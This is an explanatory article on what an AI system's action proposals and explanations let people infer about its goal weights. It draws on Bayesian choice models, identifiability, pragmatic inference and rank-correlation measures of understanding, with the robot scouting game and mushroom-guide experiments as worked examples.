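# Explanations and action proposals in human-AI collaboration: what each tells people about a system's objectives

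## What proposals and explanations are

In human-AI collaboration, a person and an AI system share a task, and the person has to work out from the system's messages what it is trying to achieve and what it will do next. A proposal states an action the system suggests or intends to take, without giving reasons. An explanation states why the system favours an action or gave an answer, such as the goals served, the drawbacks accepted or the criterion applied. For example, a robot scouting unknown ground for a human commander might tell her, "I propose the northern route because it saves time, though it means collecting fewer resources." The part before "because" is a proposal, and the rest is an explanation.

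The example closely follows an experiment in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022). The experiment used a computer game in which three robot scouts look for a safe path across a map of 20 by 20 tiles. A human commander accepts or rejects the routes they propose but cannot steer them. Some players saw only the proposals, and others also read explanations.

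The commander could also learn by watching the robot set off along the northern route. This is a demonstration, meaning behaviour shown to an observer. Robotics papers call it a rollout when the robot demonstrates its current policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. A proposed route and a demonstrated one carry much the same information, and neither comes with a reason. The commander can still refuse a proposal, but a demonstration has the advantage of showing what the robot actually did. A robot's actions can differ from its proposal even without deception. In the game of Yuan and colleagues, a scout follows an accepted plan only as far as the map allows, because an obstacle that no scout has yet seen may block the way.

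### The weights behind a choice

Behind the choice of route stands what Yuan and colleagues call a value function: the relative weights that a system gives to its goals. Their game has four goals, namely saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring tiles and collecting resources, and the four weights add up to 1. The researchers wrote seven such sets of weights. Four of them have one dominant goal, two have a pair of equally important goals, and the last values everything except resources. For each plan it considers, the scouts' planner forecasts how far the plan would advance each goal, multiplies each forecast by the goal's weight and adds up the products:

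score(plan) = w₁f₁(plan) + w₂f₂(plan) + w₃f₃(plan) + w₄f₄(plan)

The robot proposes the plan with the highest score. Suppose a northern route scores 8 for time and 2 for resources, and a southern route scores 3 for time and 6 for resources. With weights of 0.6 on time and 0.4 on resources, the northern route totals 5.6 and the southern route 4.2, so the robot proposes the northern route. With weights of 0.3 on time and 0.7 on resources, the totals are 3.8 and 5.1, so it proposes the southern route even though the map is the same.

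The phrase "value function" has another and commoner meaning in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act so as to collect as much reward as it can. There it means the reward an agent can expect from a given state onward if it follows a given policy:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | the agent starts in state s]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The weights enter one stage earlier. They fix how much reward each outcome brings, and expected future reward then follows from the weights, the surroundings and the policy together. Expected future reward therefore changes as the robot moves about the map, while the weights can stay the same wherever it stands. Many robotics papers call the weighted sum a reward function or an objective function. Huang, Held and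 colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, for instance, describe a self-driving car's objective as a weighted combination of features such as efficiency and distance from other cars, and a car with a heavy weight on efficiency is what a passenger would call aggressive. For a collaborator the weights are the thing to find out, since they carry over from one situation to the next.

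The scouts in the scouting game have no fixed values of their own. The commander holds the true weights, which are the mission for that game. The scouts start with a weight of 0.25 on every goal and revise their estimate as she accepts and rejects proposals. The value function that explains a scout's behaviour at a given moment is therefore its current estimate of the commander's, which may be wrong. In other systems, an engineer may have written the weights, or a learning algorithm may have extracted them from data. In each case, the system's value function is the set of weights it acts on, wherever they came from and whether or not anyone would endorse them.

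This account is an idealisation. It assumes that a system has a short list of goals, that their contributions simply add up, and, in the model of Huang and colleagues, that the observer already knows what the goals are. A scout in a game meets these conditions because its designers built it that way, but a large neural network may contain no such list.

### Benefits, trade-offs and weights

Explanations differ in how much of the value function they reveal. The least revealing kind names a benefit, such as "because it saves time". Players in the brief-explanation group of the scouting game read sentences like this, such as one saying that a scout's proposed route was "in the top 1% of sampled trajectories when saving time". The commander learns from this that the route is fast and may reasonably guess that speed matters to the scout's choice, but she does not learn what the scout would give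 up for speed.

An explanation that names a trade-off also includes what the chosen action gives up, as in "It saves time but collects fewer resources." The full-explanation group read messages like this, including one about a scout that would save more time but explore less of the map and collect fewer resources. The commander learns from such a message that the gain in time outweighed the loss for this route, but not how much weight the robot gives each goal. In the invented example above, robots with weights of 0.6 and 0.9 on time would both go north, and both could truthfully send the same message.

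The most revealing kind of explanation gives the weights themselves, such as "time counts for 60 per cent and resources for 40". Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, treat this as the most direct and complete way to communicate an agent's objectives. They also list intermediate forms, such as showing only the most important goals or merging several goals into one broader concept. They class all of these as "feature space" techniques, which describe the objectives, as distinct from "policy space" techniques, which show behaviour.

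Stating the weights makes it harder to test whether explanations help. Researchers often test value inference, a person's estimate of the system's value function, by asking for the weights. Yuan and colleagues had players move four sliders, one per goal, to show how much importance they thought the scouts gave to each. If a message had just listed the four percentages, a player could have copied them and scored well without inferring anything. A message that names a benefit or a trade-off still requires some inference. These kinds of message can overlap, however. The researchers describe the full explanations as covering both the gains and costs of a scout's plan and how the scouts' weights were changing, so those explanations partly disclosed the answer.

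How much an explanation discloses is separate from whether it is faithful. A faithful explanation reflects the considerations that determined the system's behaviour. Suppose the robot chose the northern route only because a software fault had removed every southern route from its list of candidates. "Because it saves time" might still be true of the route, and the commander could check it by timing the journey, but it would be a false account of why the robot chose that route. Conversely, a brief explanation can be faithful and still leave out a great deal.

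In the scouting game, the explanations are designed to draw on the same planner that makes the choices. The program that writes them takes content from the planner, including its current estimate of the weights, and inserts it into sentence templates. Players' satisfaction ratings influence which template the program uses, but the content still comes from the planner. If a system instead produces its reasons and its decision by different processes, the reasons may not reflect how it made the decision, even if they sound plausible.

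### Knowing, predicting and deciding

A proposal or an explanation can help a person in several ways, and researchers can easily measure one and report another. She may learn more about the system's objectives by estimating its weights more accurately. She may get better at behaviour prediction, which means forecasting the system's next action or its answer to a new case. Or she may make a better decision of her own.

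Huang and colleagues argue that the key to anticipating what a robot will do in situations nobody has yet seen it in is a good understanding of its objective function. By their standard, a passenger understands a car's objective function well enough if she has a feel for the trade-offs it makes, even if she can't write down the weights. Their argument seems right for new situations in which the trade-offs matter, but a person can also predict a robot's behavior without understanding its objective, or understand its objective and still fail to predict its behavior.

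A person can know a robot's objectives and still fail to predict what it will do. For example, the commander might know that the robot weights time at 0.6 and resources at 0.4, but not that it has detected a rockfall on the northern route. The rockfall cuts that route's time score from 8 to 3, which lowers its total to 2.6, so the robot goes south when she expected it to go north. Sanneman and Shah raise a related worry, that people who understand all the goals and weights may be unable to turn them into an optimal plan. Chess beginners have a similar problem when they know the rules but can't find a good move. Sanneman and Shah offered this worry as a reason for running an experiment, and their paper has no data on how often it happens.

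People can also predict what a system will do without knowing its objectives. A commander who has watched the robot go north on ten similar maps will predict north on the eleventh, and she will be right whether the robot's weight on time is 0.6 or 0.9. Huang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car on an empty highway, which keeps to its lane and drives at the speed limit however it trades efficiency against distance from other cars. Its behavior is easy to predict but doesn't show people whether the car is aggressive. The commander's ignorance of the weight becomes apparent only when the situation changes. If a new southern route scored 6 for time and 9 for resources, and the northern route scored the same as before, a robot with a weight of 0.6 on time would take the southern route and one with 0.9 would not.

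Some evidence suggests that the two can vary separately in real data as well as in invented cases. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, reports that Sanneman and Shah studied how well an agent's reward function matches people's goals. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying quantities behind many measurements, and found two, which they called "feature alignment" and "policy alignment". This is only a parallel, because agreement between a person and a machine differs from the person's understanding of the machine.

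A person can make a better decision without knowing the weights or having a forecast. Suppose the commander is short of resources and rejects the northern route after reading that it yields fewer of them. The explanation has helped her by telling her about the route, even if she never considered the robot's priorities. A proposal without an explanation can also improve her decision. If the robot sees the ground better than she does and usually picks well, she gains by accepting its proposal, even though she learns nothing about why it chose it.

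Understanding the system doesn't always improve what a person does, either. Players who read full explanations in the scouting game estimated the scouts' weights more accurately than players who read brief ones, but their feedback brought the scouts no closer to the true weights. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the players may have been unable to attend to the extra detail, or that a choice between "accept" and "reject" is too coarse for a finer understanding to make a difference.

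### Correcting a system and working alongside it

Someone who only takes a system's advice may need only a better decision, but someone who collaborates with the system needs more than that, because it will keep acting after the decision is made.

One of them is to correct a system whose objectives are wrong, which requires her to know what they are. Proposals can be enough to reveal a gross error. Yuan and colleagues have their scouts propose the plan that looks best under their current estimate of the weights, even when another question would get more information from the commander, partly to give her a sense of that estimate. If all three scouts propose routes that ignore suspicious devices, and investigating devices matters to the mission, she can tell that something is wrong and reject them. A smaller error is harder to catch this way, and a good proposal is weak evidence that there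 is no error. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020), a paper on testing whether a robot's values match a person's, considers robots that a tester can question only about single actions. The right action in one situation does not establish a match, because the tester can never be sure that the robot would choose the same way if she asked again.

It also helps to know which weight is wrong. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table, leaving the robot to infer her objectives from the demonstrations. She keeps the cup upright every time but passes a nearby laptop at varying distances, so the robot cannot tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was busy with the cup. If it wrongly concludes that she doesn't care, it will later carry coffee too close to the laptop. In the paper's method,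 the robot states what it is unsure of ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind. Although this sentence gives no reason for any action, the teacher learns from it where to direct her effort, which she would not learn from a general impression that the robot is careless.

The need is more pressing when the system learns from everything the person does. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) model a human who chooses her actions partly for what the robot will learn from them, and a robot that takes this into account when interpreting them. Sanneman and Shah point out that to teach well, she must keep track of the robot's current estimate of her goals, which in some settings may be more than a person can do unaided. An explanation that reports this estimate faithfully makes it easier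 to track. An unfaithful one could lead her to correct a weight that was already right.

A collaborator also has to predict what the system will do so that she can fit her own actions around it. Huang and colleagues describe a self-driving car that has to change lanes quickly before a right turn and brakes hard to merge behind another vehicle. A passenger who knows that the car puts safety well ahead of efficiency will expect the braking, but one who doesn't may be frightened. For someone who works next to a robot arm or plans her own route around a scout's, a wrong prediction can have worse consequences than fright. In the scouting game, the scouts may make proposals only once in each round. If the commander rejects one, that scout revises its estimate of her weights and carries out a new plan without asking again, so she has to decide without seeing the route that would replace the one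 she rejects.

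## What each can reveal in theory

A person who hears a proposal has to infer from the action the weights that would have produced it. Formal models treat this as Bayesian inference. The observer starts with a belief about how likely each value function is, works out how probable the action would be under each one, and shifts her belief towards those that made it probable. This requires a choice model, an assumption about how likely an agent is to pick each option given its value function.

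The usual assumption is the Boltzmann model, which makes better options exponentially more likely. In the notation of the previous section, with w for the weights and c for an option such as a route, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, in effect use this formula:

P(c | w) = exp(β · score(c, w)) / Σ exp(β · score(c′, w))

The sum runs over every option c′ that the agent could have picked. The number β, called the inverse temperature or rationality coefficient, sets how closely choices follow scores. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows it picks the best option almost every time. The observer then applies Bayes' rule:

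P(w | c) ∝ P(c | w) · P(w)

The model is a special case of a rule that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Jeon and colleagues also derive it from the modest assumption that an agent settles for choices that are, on average, within some margin of the best. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to random-utility models as an alternative, in which the agent adds a random disturbance to each option's score and then picks the option with the highest total.

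Most of this literature studies machines that infer what a person wants by watching her, whereas in the collaborations covered here, the person infers the system's objectives. The same formulas apply in both cases, but a person is much less likely than a program to follow them exactly. They therefore measure how much information a message contains, but not how much of it the person will extract.

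### Two routes and three value functions

Suppose a commander thinks her robot has one of three value functions weighting time and resources: time-focused (0.8, 0.2), balanced (0.5, 0.5) or resource-focused (0.2, 0.8). At first she considers them equally likely, and she takes β to be 5. The robot has two possible routes and proposes route A.

On one map, A scores 0.9 for time and 0.5 for resources, while B scores 0.3 and 0.6. This is the easy map, because A is much better than B for time and only slightly worse for resources. On the hard map, A scores 0.9 for time and 0.1 for resources, while B scores 0.1 and 0.9.

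| Map | Value function | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of proposing A | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Time-focused | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Easy | Balanced | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Easy | Resource-focused | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Hard | Time-focused | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Hard | Balanced | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Hard | Resource-focused | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

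On the easy map, all three value functions rate A above B, so the proposal of A barely changes the one-third probability she gives each. A resource-focused robot would often propose B by accident because the two routes are nearly equal in value to it, so seeing A makes that objective slightly less likely. If the robot never made such mistakes, the proposal would not change her belief at all.

On the hard map, the same proposal, "I propose route A", nearly rules out a resource-focused robot, because the three value functions differ on whether the time saved is worth the resources lost. The easy map also has a trade-off, since A gives up 0.1 on resources, but all three value functions resolve it the same way, so she learns almost nothing from the proposal.

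### Why more than one value function fits

The easy map is a small example of the identifiability problem, which is best known from inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers an agent's objective from its actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that under most choice models several reward functions fit any given policy, so behaviour only partially identifies the reward. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) states that infinitely many reward functions fit behaviour in a single task equally well.

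Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because adding the same amount to every reward or multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes no decision. As *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) remarks, an agent shouldn't care whether its reward is counted in dollars or cents. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 removes most of this freedom. The Boltzmann model restores a little of it, because β and the scores enter the formula only as a product. An observer who knows neither can't distinguish an agent with a lot at stake from one that chooses carefully.

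The rest of the ambiguity matters because value functions that agree on the easy map will differ on the hard one. The natural remedy is to watch the agent in more situations. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) finds that, in the settings it studies, observing two agents with the same reward function can be enough to determine that function up to a constant, if the agents differ in how heavily they discount the future or in how their actions affect the world. More simply, the commander can look at proposals from several hard maps. A second hard map with the same result would take her belief to about 0.77, 0.23 and 0.01.

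Watching the robot on more maps will not help an observer who is unsure how it turns its values into choices. A planner that maximizes a score and a planner that minimizes the negative of that score make identical choices everywhere, though their values are opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that observation alone is not enough to split a policy uniquely into a planner and a reward function. Preferring simpler splits does not solve this. The observer has to assume something about what counts as reasonable planning. The engineer who wrote the planner for a scout in a game can supply that assumption, but the user of an opaque system has to take it on trust.

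A wrong choice model can seriously mislead people even when it looks close to the truth. Suppose the robot always proposes the route with the highest score, while the commander still assumes β = 5. On ten easy maps in a row, it will propose A every time, whichever of the three value functions it has. She treats each proposal as a separate piece of weak evidence, and by the tenth she gives the time-focused value function a probability of 0.82, although she has learned nothing about the weights. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), which offers an alternative model for people whose mistakes are systematic, warns more generally that if the Boltzmann model cannot account for behaviour when the reward is known, inverting it will not recover the right reward.

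She can also be wrong about which options the robot had. Jeon and colleagues note that an observer often has to guess which alternatives the agent was choosing from, and that a bad guess can spoil the inference. Suppose that on the hard map the robot has found B blocked and has compared A only with a third route, which scores 0.3 for time and 0.1 for resources. Its proposal should then move her belief to about 0.39, 0.34 and 0.27. If she thinks B was available, her belief will move to 0.61, 0.33 and 0.06 instead. The proposal alone gives her no way to notice the error, but the explanation "I propose A because B is blocked" would correct it.

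### What "because" adds

On the easy map, the robot could also give a reason by saying, "I propose route A because it saves time." Suppose a time-focused robot would add this reason with probability 0.9, and a balanced or resource-focused one with probability 0.1. The commander multiplies her belief after the proposal (0.41, 0.35, 0.25) by these probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives about 0.86, 0.08 and 0.06. She has learned more from the explanation on an easy map than she did from the bare proposal on a hard one, and she did not have to wait for a hard map.

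If all three kinds of robot would add the reason equally often, the multiplier is the same for each and cancels out. Her probabilities stay at 0.41, 0.35 and 0.25, however sensible the reason sounds.

The result therefore depends on where the 0.9 and the 0.1 come from. A formal account of "because" shows why they do not come from the truth of the sentence. In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) propose that "this happened because of X" is true when X was an actual cause of it. In simple cases, that means it would not have happened without X. Their example is Alice, who comes back from a work trip with a tan. Her friend Bob asks why, and she says she was in Rome. Bob can infer from the literal meaning alone that it was sunny there, because otherwise being in Rome could not have caused the tan.

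The same test applies to the robot. If A's time score on the easy map were lowered to 0.3, level with B's, A would have no advantage to offset B's small lead in resources, and all three value functions would favour B. Saving time was therefore a cause of the proposal whichever value function the robot has, so the explanation "because it saves time" is true in every case. A commander who already knows both routes' scores learns nothing about the weights from the explanation's literal meaning.

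What can tell her about the weights is the rule by which the robot picks its words. Three honest rules give three different results on the easy map:

- The robot names a goal on which A beats B. All three kinds of robot would say "time", so her belief does not change.
- The robot names the goal that contributed most to A's score. Time contributes 0.72 out of 0.82 for a time-focused robot and 0.45 out of 0.70 for a balanced one, but only 0.18 out of 0.58 for a resource-focused one, which would have named resources. Her belief becomes 0.54, 0.46 and 0.
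- The robot names the goal with the largest weight, tossing a coin if the weights are equal. Her belief becomes 0.70, 0.30 and 0.

All three rules produce the same sentence, so readers can't tell from it which rule was used. A designer who wants explanations to help people infer a system's values would do well to publish the rule.

As the example shows, a proposal reveals something about the weights only if it involves a trade-off on which the candidate value functions would lead to different choices. An explanation is informative only if the system's real values affect whether it gives that explanation. A commander can often check the first condition herself by looking at the map. To check the second, she needs to know how the system generates its reasons, and for a language model, researchers have to measure this.

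### Instructions and descriptions

Neither condition determines which kind of message a helpful speaker should choose. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) presents the most complete model of that choice, in which a speaker who knows which mushrooms are good advises a listener who does not.

There are nine kinds of mushroom, one for each combination of three colours and three textures. Each colour and each texture has a value between −2 and 2, and a mushroom's reward is the sum of the two:

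R(a, w) = w · φ(a)

where φ(a) lists the features of mushroom a and w lists their values. This is the same weighted sum as the scouts' score. The listener visits patches that each contain three of the nine kinds, which makes 84 possible patches, and picks one mushroom from each. The speaker sees only the first patch and can send one message.

An instruction names a mushroom, such as "take the spotted red one". A listener who takes it literally picks that mushroom if it is in the patch and otherwise picks at random. Sumers and colleagues call an instruction a partial policy because it fixes the choice in only some patches. A description gives the value of one feature, such as "blue is worth −2". The literal listener discards every set of feature values that conflicts with the description, averages each mushroom's reward over the remaining sets, and picks a mushroom by applying a Boltzmann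 rule to those averages.

The speaker chooses the message that will earn the listener most. How well a message u does in the visible patch s is

U_present(u) = Σ π(a | u, s) · R(a, w)

where π(a | u, s) is the probability that the listener picks mushroom a after hearing u. U_future(u) is the average of the same quantity over all the patches that might come later. If the listener will make H choices in total, the speaker maximises

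U(u) = (1/H) · U_present(u) + (1 − 1/H) · U_future(u)

The horizon, H, represents the listener's autonomy. At H = 1, only one choice matters, and the speaker is present for it. As H grows, the visible patch matters less.

Instructions work best at H = 1 because they can always single out the best mushroom in view. With only three mushrooms to choose from, a well-chosen description often works nearly as well, but the advantage of instructions grows as the number of mushrooms in the patch increases. Instructions work poorly at longer horizons because any given mushroom appears in only a third of patches and the instruction is useless in the rest, whereas a fact about green or blue applies wherever those colours appear. In simulation, the best message at short horizons concerns the spotted red mushroom in view. At medium horizons it is a warning about blue, and at long horizons it is a fact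 about green, even though green is irrelevant to the current patch. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper that relied on simulations alone, found that speakers used only descriptions once H exceeded 2.

Sumers and colleagues then tested whether people talk this way. They recruited 119 participants online to act as mushroom guides, and 99 passed the comprehension and attention checks. Each advised 28 tourists, picking every message from drop-down menus of 9 instructions and 16 descriptions. Each tourist would visit one visible patch and then zero, one or three unknown ones, for horizons of 1, 2 and 4. Guides were not told how their tourists fared. They mostly gave instructions at a horizon of 1 and descriptions at the longer horizons, as the model predicts, and nearly all of them used both.

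A speaker who cares only about the listener's results has a reason to exaggerate, for instance by saying that spots are worth 2 when they are worth 1, because the listener will then act on the advice more firmly. Contrary to the model, the guides generally chose the true statement even when exaggerating would have earned more. A machine speaker built to maximise its listener's results might exaggerate, so the descriptions it gives as explanations could be useful but inaccurate.

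In this work a human speaks and an artificial agent listens. Nobody in the experiment tried to understand an AI system, so applying the model to AI speakers is an inference. It seems reasonable in outline, because a proposal resembles an instruction and an explanation that states weights resembles a description. H then becomes the number of later situations in which the person will have to anticipate or correct the system. In the model, the advantage of stating the weights grows with that number.

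But the match is inexact in two ways. An explanation such as "because it saves time" gives no value for any feature, so it is less informative than anything Sumers and colleagues count as a description. Their speaker also knows the right values, which the listener should adopt, whereas a commander may want to learn the robot's weights precisely because she suspects they are wrong. A utility formula that measures success by the speaker's own values can't account for the benefit of a message that helps her object to them.

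### What a speaker leaves out

Listeners also learn from what a speaker could have said but did not. If Alice says "I ate some of the cookies", Bob will usually conclude that she did not eat them all. Her sentence would be true even if she had eaten them all, but Bob reasons that she would then have said "all", because it is more informative. Linguists call this pragmatic inference.

Sumers and colleagues and Harding and colleagues both build on the Rational Speech Acts framework, which turns this into three steps. A literal listener takes words at their dictionary meaning. A speaker chooses words with that listener in mind, usually by a Boltzmann rule. A pragmatic listener then works backwards from the words to the speaker's situation, just as the commander worked backwards from a route to the weights. The commander's 0.9 and 0.1 were also a model of a speaker, but without an explanation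 of why the robot talks that way.

The mushroom guides' messages show how much this can reveal. Sumers and colleagues fed the 2,772 messages to several artificial listeners and measured the average reward each would earn in future patches. The literal listener earned 0.79 per choice. A pragmatic listener that did not know the speaker's horizon, and estimated it along with the feature values, earned 0.94. The gain came entirely from instructions, where reasoning about why the speaker would pick that mushroom added 0.42 on average. On descriptions, the pragmatic listener earned 0.07 less than the literal one. If this carried over to people listening to machines, they would benefit from thinking about the reasons behind a bare proposal, but would do better to take a plain statement of weights literally.

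In the model, the pragmatic listener also learns from what the speaker leaves out. On hearing that green is worth 2, the listener concludes that no texture is likely to be worth 2 or −2, because a helpful speaker would probably have mentioned a feature that important. Similarly, if a scout justifies a route by the time it saves and never mentions suspicious devices, the commander may conclude that the scout gives little weight to devices.

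Inaction can be informative, just as silence can. In ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen built by Fisac and colleagues, a human wants soup while her robot believes she wants salad. At one point she waits when she could have added spinach. A robot that expects her to act informatively takes this as a sign that she wants soup, but a robot without that expectation misses the hint. With four possible recipes and β = 5, simulated pairs who reasoned about each other this way cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for pairs who did not. With a much noisier human (β = 1), the rates fell to 29% and 24%, so the benefit depends on a partner whose choices are deliberate. The two sides also have to share a convention. Fisac and colleagues point out that a person could press a blue button to ask for a red object, as long as the robot expected it.

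### When the listener has the wrong speaker in mind

*Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences* (2023) explains that inferring "not all" from "some" requires that the speaker is trying to inform, that she knows the facts, and that the stronger statement would have been relevant. It reports that even between humans, how often listeners make this inference varies greatly between sentences and between pairs of words.

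A machine can fail any of these requirements and still give an explanation that sounds normal. Suppose the robot's software gives only one reason and always picks a goal on which the chosen route does best. On the easy map it will say "because it saves time" whatever its weights are. A commander who thinks a time-focused robot is nine times as likely as the others to say this will still update her beliefs to 0.86, 0.08 and 0.06. If the robot is in fact resource-focused, her belief in the truth was 0.25 after the proposal alone, and the explanation, though accurate, has lowered it to 0.06. Harding and colleagues measure how good an explanation is by how much better the listener does in her later decisions than she would have done without it, and this measure can be negative. It would be negative here if she went on to rely on the robot in a place where resources mattered.

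Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, examine whether it is safer for a robot that learns from a person's demonstrations to read too much into them or too little. In their example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass, and it sees the person take the pavement. If grass is allowed, a person who is only trying to reach her destination is equally likely to take either path, while a person who is teaching always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed. If it assumes the person is not teaching, its belief that grass is allowed falls to one third. If it assumes she is teaching, that belief falls to zero, so if she was not, the robot is now certain that grass is forbidden when that may well be false.

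Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds whenever the human and the robot share a payoff. A literal robot paired with a human who teaches never does worse than a robot that expects teaching paired with a human who doesn't teach. The proof assumes only that each robot responds as well as possible to the kind of human it expects, and that a human who teaches does at least as well with a literal robot as one who doesn't.

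Milli and Dragan also tested both robots on demonstrations from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people moved across a grid of coloured tiles. Some tiles were safe and others carried a penalty. Some participants knew that a learner would study their moves. Even from these people's demonstrations, the literal robot inferred the tile values at least as accurately as the other robot, although the difference in that group was not significant. One reason seems to be that people told to teach don't always do it. The teaching model explained the behaviour of only 70% of them better than the literal model did. Replacing it with a model that predicted their behaviour better did not improve the robot's inferences. Milli and Dragan show that a model can get better at predicting what someone does while getting worse at inferring what that person wants.

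Sumers and colleagues found a similar hazard in language in their companion paper. When a speaker was thinking only of the patch in view and the listener assumed a longer horizon, the listener overgeneralised and did worse than one who took the words literally. A commander makes this mistake if she takes "go north", said about one map, as a statement of the robot's priorities. In the mushroom experiment, estimating the speaker's horizon protected well against this error, and did marginally better than using the true horizon (0.94 against 0.93) because the guides did not follow the theory exactly.

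How people interpret an AI speaker in practice is much less clear. *Speaker effects in language comprehension* (2024), a review, finds that researchers have paid little attention to how people comprehend the language of artificial agents. Some later work suggests that people treat these agents differently from other people. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes an experiment in which the same pun produced a smaller brain response when participants thought it came from an artificial partner. *Capable but not cooperative?* studies how participants interpret messages they believe ChatGPT wrote. It raises the possibility that people think a system is competent but don't expect it to cooperate in the way that pragmatic inference requires. Such listeners would infer little from what a machine leaves out. That would protect them from the one-reason template, but they would also miss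 the hint when a well-designed system left something out on purpose.

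## How studies measure a person's understanding

The formulas measure how much a commander could learn from a message, but researchers need an experiment to find out how much she did learn. They also have to decide what would count as evidence. The commander might report the robot's weights, pick out the behaviour that fits them, forecast the robot's next move or rate her own understanding. Sanneman and Shah observed in 2021 that earlier studies had used various tests, with no standard one. They proposed giving people four tests together, two about the goals and their weights and two about behaviour.

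### Reporting the weights

In the test that Sanneman and Shah call free response, people describe in their own words which factors the robot uses and how important each one is. In feature sub-selection, they read a list of possible goals, some of them decoys, then select the ones they think the robot uses and give them weights. Both tests have the same scoring rule. The researcher puts the goals a person named and her pairwise comparisons ("time matters more than devices") into a set H, builds a matching set R for the robot, and computes

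score = |H ∩ R| / |H ∪ R|

which is the number of items the two sets share, divided by the number of different items in the two together. Suppose the robot ranks time above devices and devices above resources. That makes three goals and three comparisons. A person who names only time and resources, in the right order, has three correct items and scores 3/6 = 0.5. If she also selects exploration, a decoy, and ranks it last, she adds three wrong items and drops to 3/9 = 0.33.

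A list of possible goals makes answers easy to score, but it also suggests goals that people would never have thought of. Free-response questions avoid this, but researchers then have to score written answers. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) gave 25% for each of four basic ideas about how a game-playing agent worked, with small additions for subtler points and small deductions for errors. Two researchers coded the same fifth of the answers and agreed more than 80% of the time, and then one of them coded the rest.

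If everyone knows the goals already, as in the scouting game, a researcher can compare orderings instead. Kendall's rank correlation does this by counting pairs. A pair is concordant if the player and the robot put the two goals in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders:

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Four goals make six pairs. If the robot's order is time, devices, exploration, resources, and a player swaps the last two, five pairs agree and one does not, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. τ ranges from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical orders. The scale is coarse because four untied goals allow only seven values. Of the 24 possible orders, 4 score 0.67 or more, so a player who guesses at random has a one in six chance of doing that well.

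The coefficient also depends only on the order of the weights, not their size. Suppose the true weights are 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, with the first for time. One player sets her sliders to 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22. She scores 1 because her order is right, even though she has missed the most important fact about this robot, that time matters far more than any other goal. Another player sets 0.70, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.10. He scores only 0.67, although none of his sliders is off by more than 0.05. He would still predict the robot's choices better than she would. For example, suppose the robot must choose between a route worth 5 for time and nothing for the other goals, and a route worth nothing for time and 8 for each other goal. It would take the first route (3.5 against 2.4), as he would expect from his weights, but she would expect it to take the second. The sum of the slider errors is a better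 measure here, at 0.84 for her and 0.10 for him, so a study that collects weights loses information if it reports only the ranks.

Ties cause a different difficulty, and they occur in two of the value functions that Yuan and colleagues wrote. Suppose the weights are 0.40, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05, and a player ranks the four goals in that order without ties. Five pairs agree, none disagrees, and one pair is tied for the robot but not for her. If the researcher counts the tied pair as zero and still divides by six, she scores 0.83. If the researcher drops the pair, she scores 1. A common compromise is Kendall's tau-b:

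τ_b = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

Here P and Q count the concordant and discordant pairs, X₀ counts the pairs tied only in one ranking, and Y₀ counts those tied only in the other. The formula gives her 5/√30 = 0.91. A player who leaves all four sliders level gets 0 under the simplest rule and no score under the other two, because both would require dividing by zero. Her answer may even be right, since the scouts begin every game with equal weights. Sliders also rarely land on exactly the same value, so the researcher has to say how small a gap counts as a tie. Readers need to know a paper's rule for ties to interpret the coefficient it reports.

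Having people rank behaviours rather than goals is one way to take the sizes of rewards into account again. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use tau-b to compare a person's ranking of behaviours with the ranking that a reward function implies. In their driving example, a safe trip is worth 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A driver who crashes one time in ten and otherwise arrives safely averages 4, so the reward function ranks him above the parked car. A person who would rather stay parked, but agrees about everything else, disagrees on one of the six pairs and scores 0.67. If a crash were worth −100, the driver's average would be −1 and the disagreement would disappear, even though the order of the three basic outcomes would stay the same. Muslimani and colleagues designed the score for engineers who want to check a reward function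 against someone's preferences. To use it as a test of understanding, a researcher would ask people to rank the behaviours as they think the robot would.

### Choosing and showing behaviour

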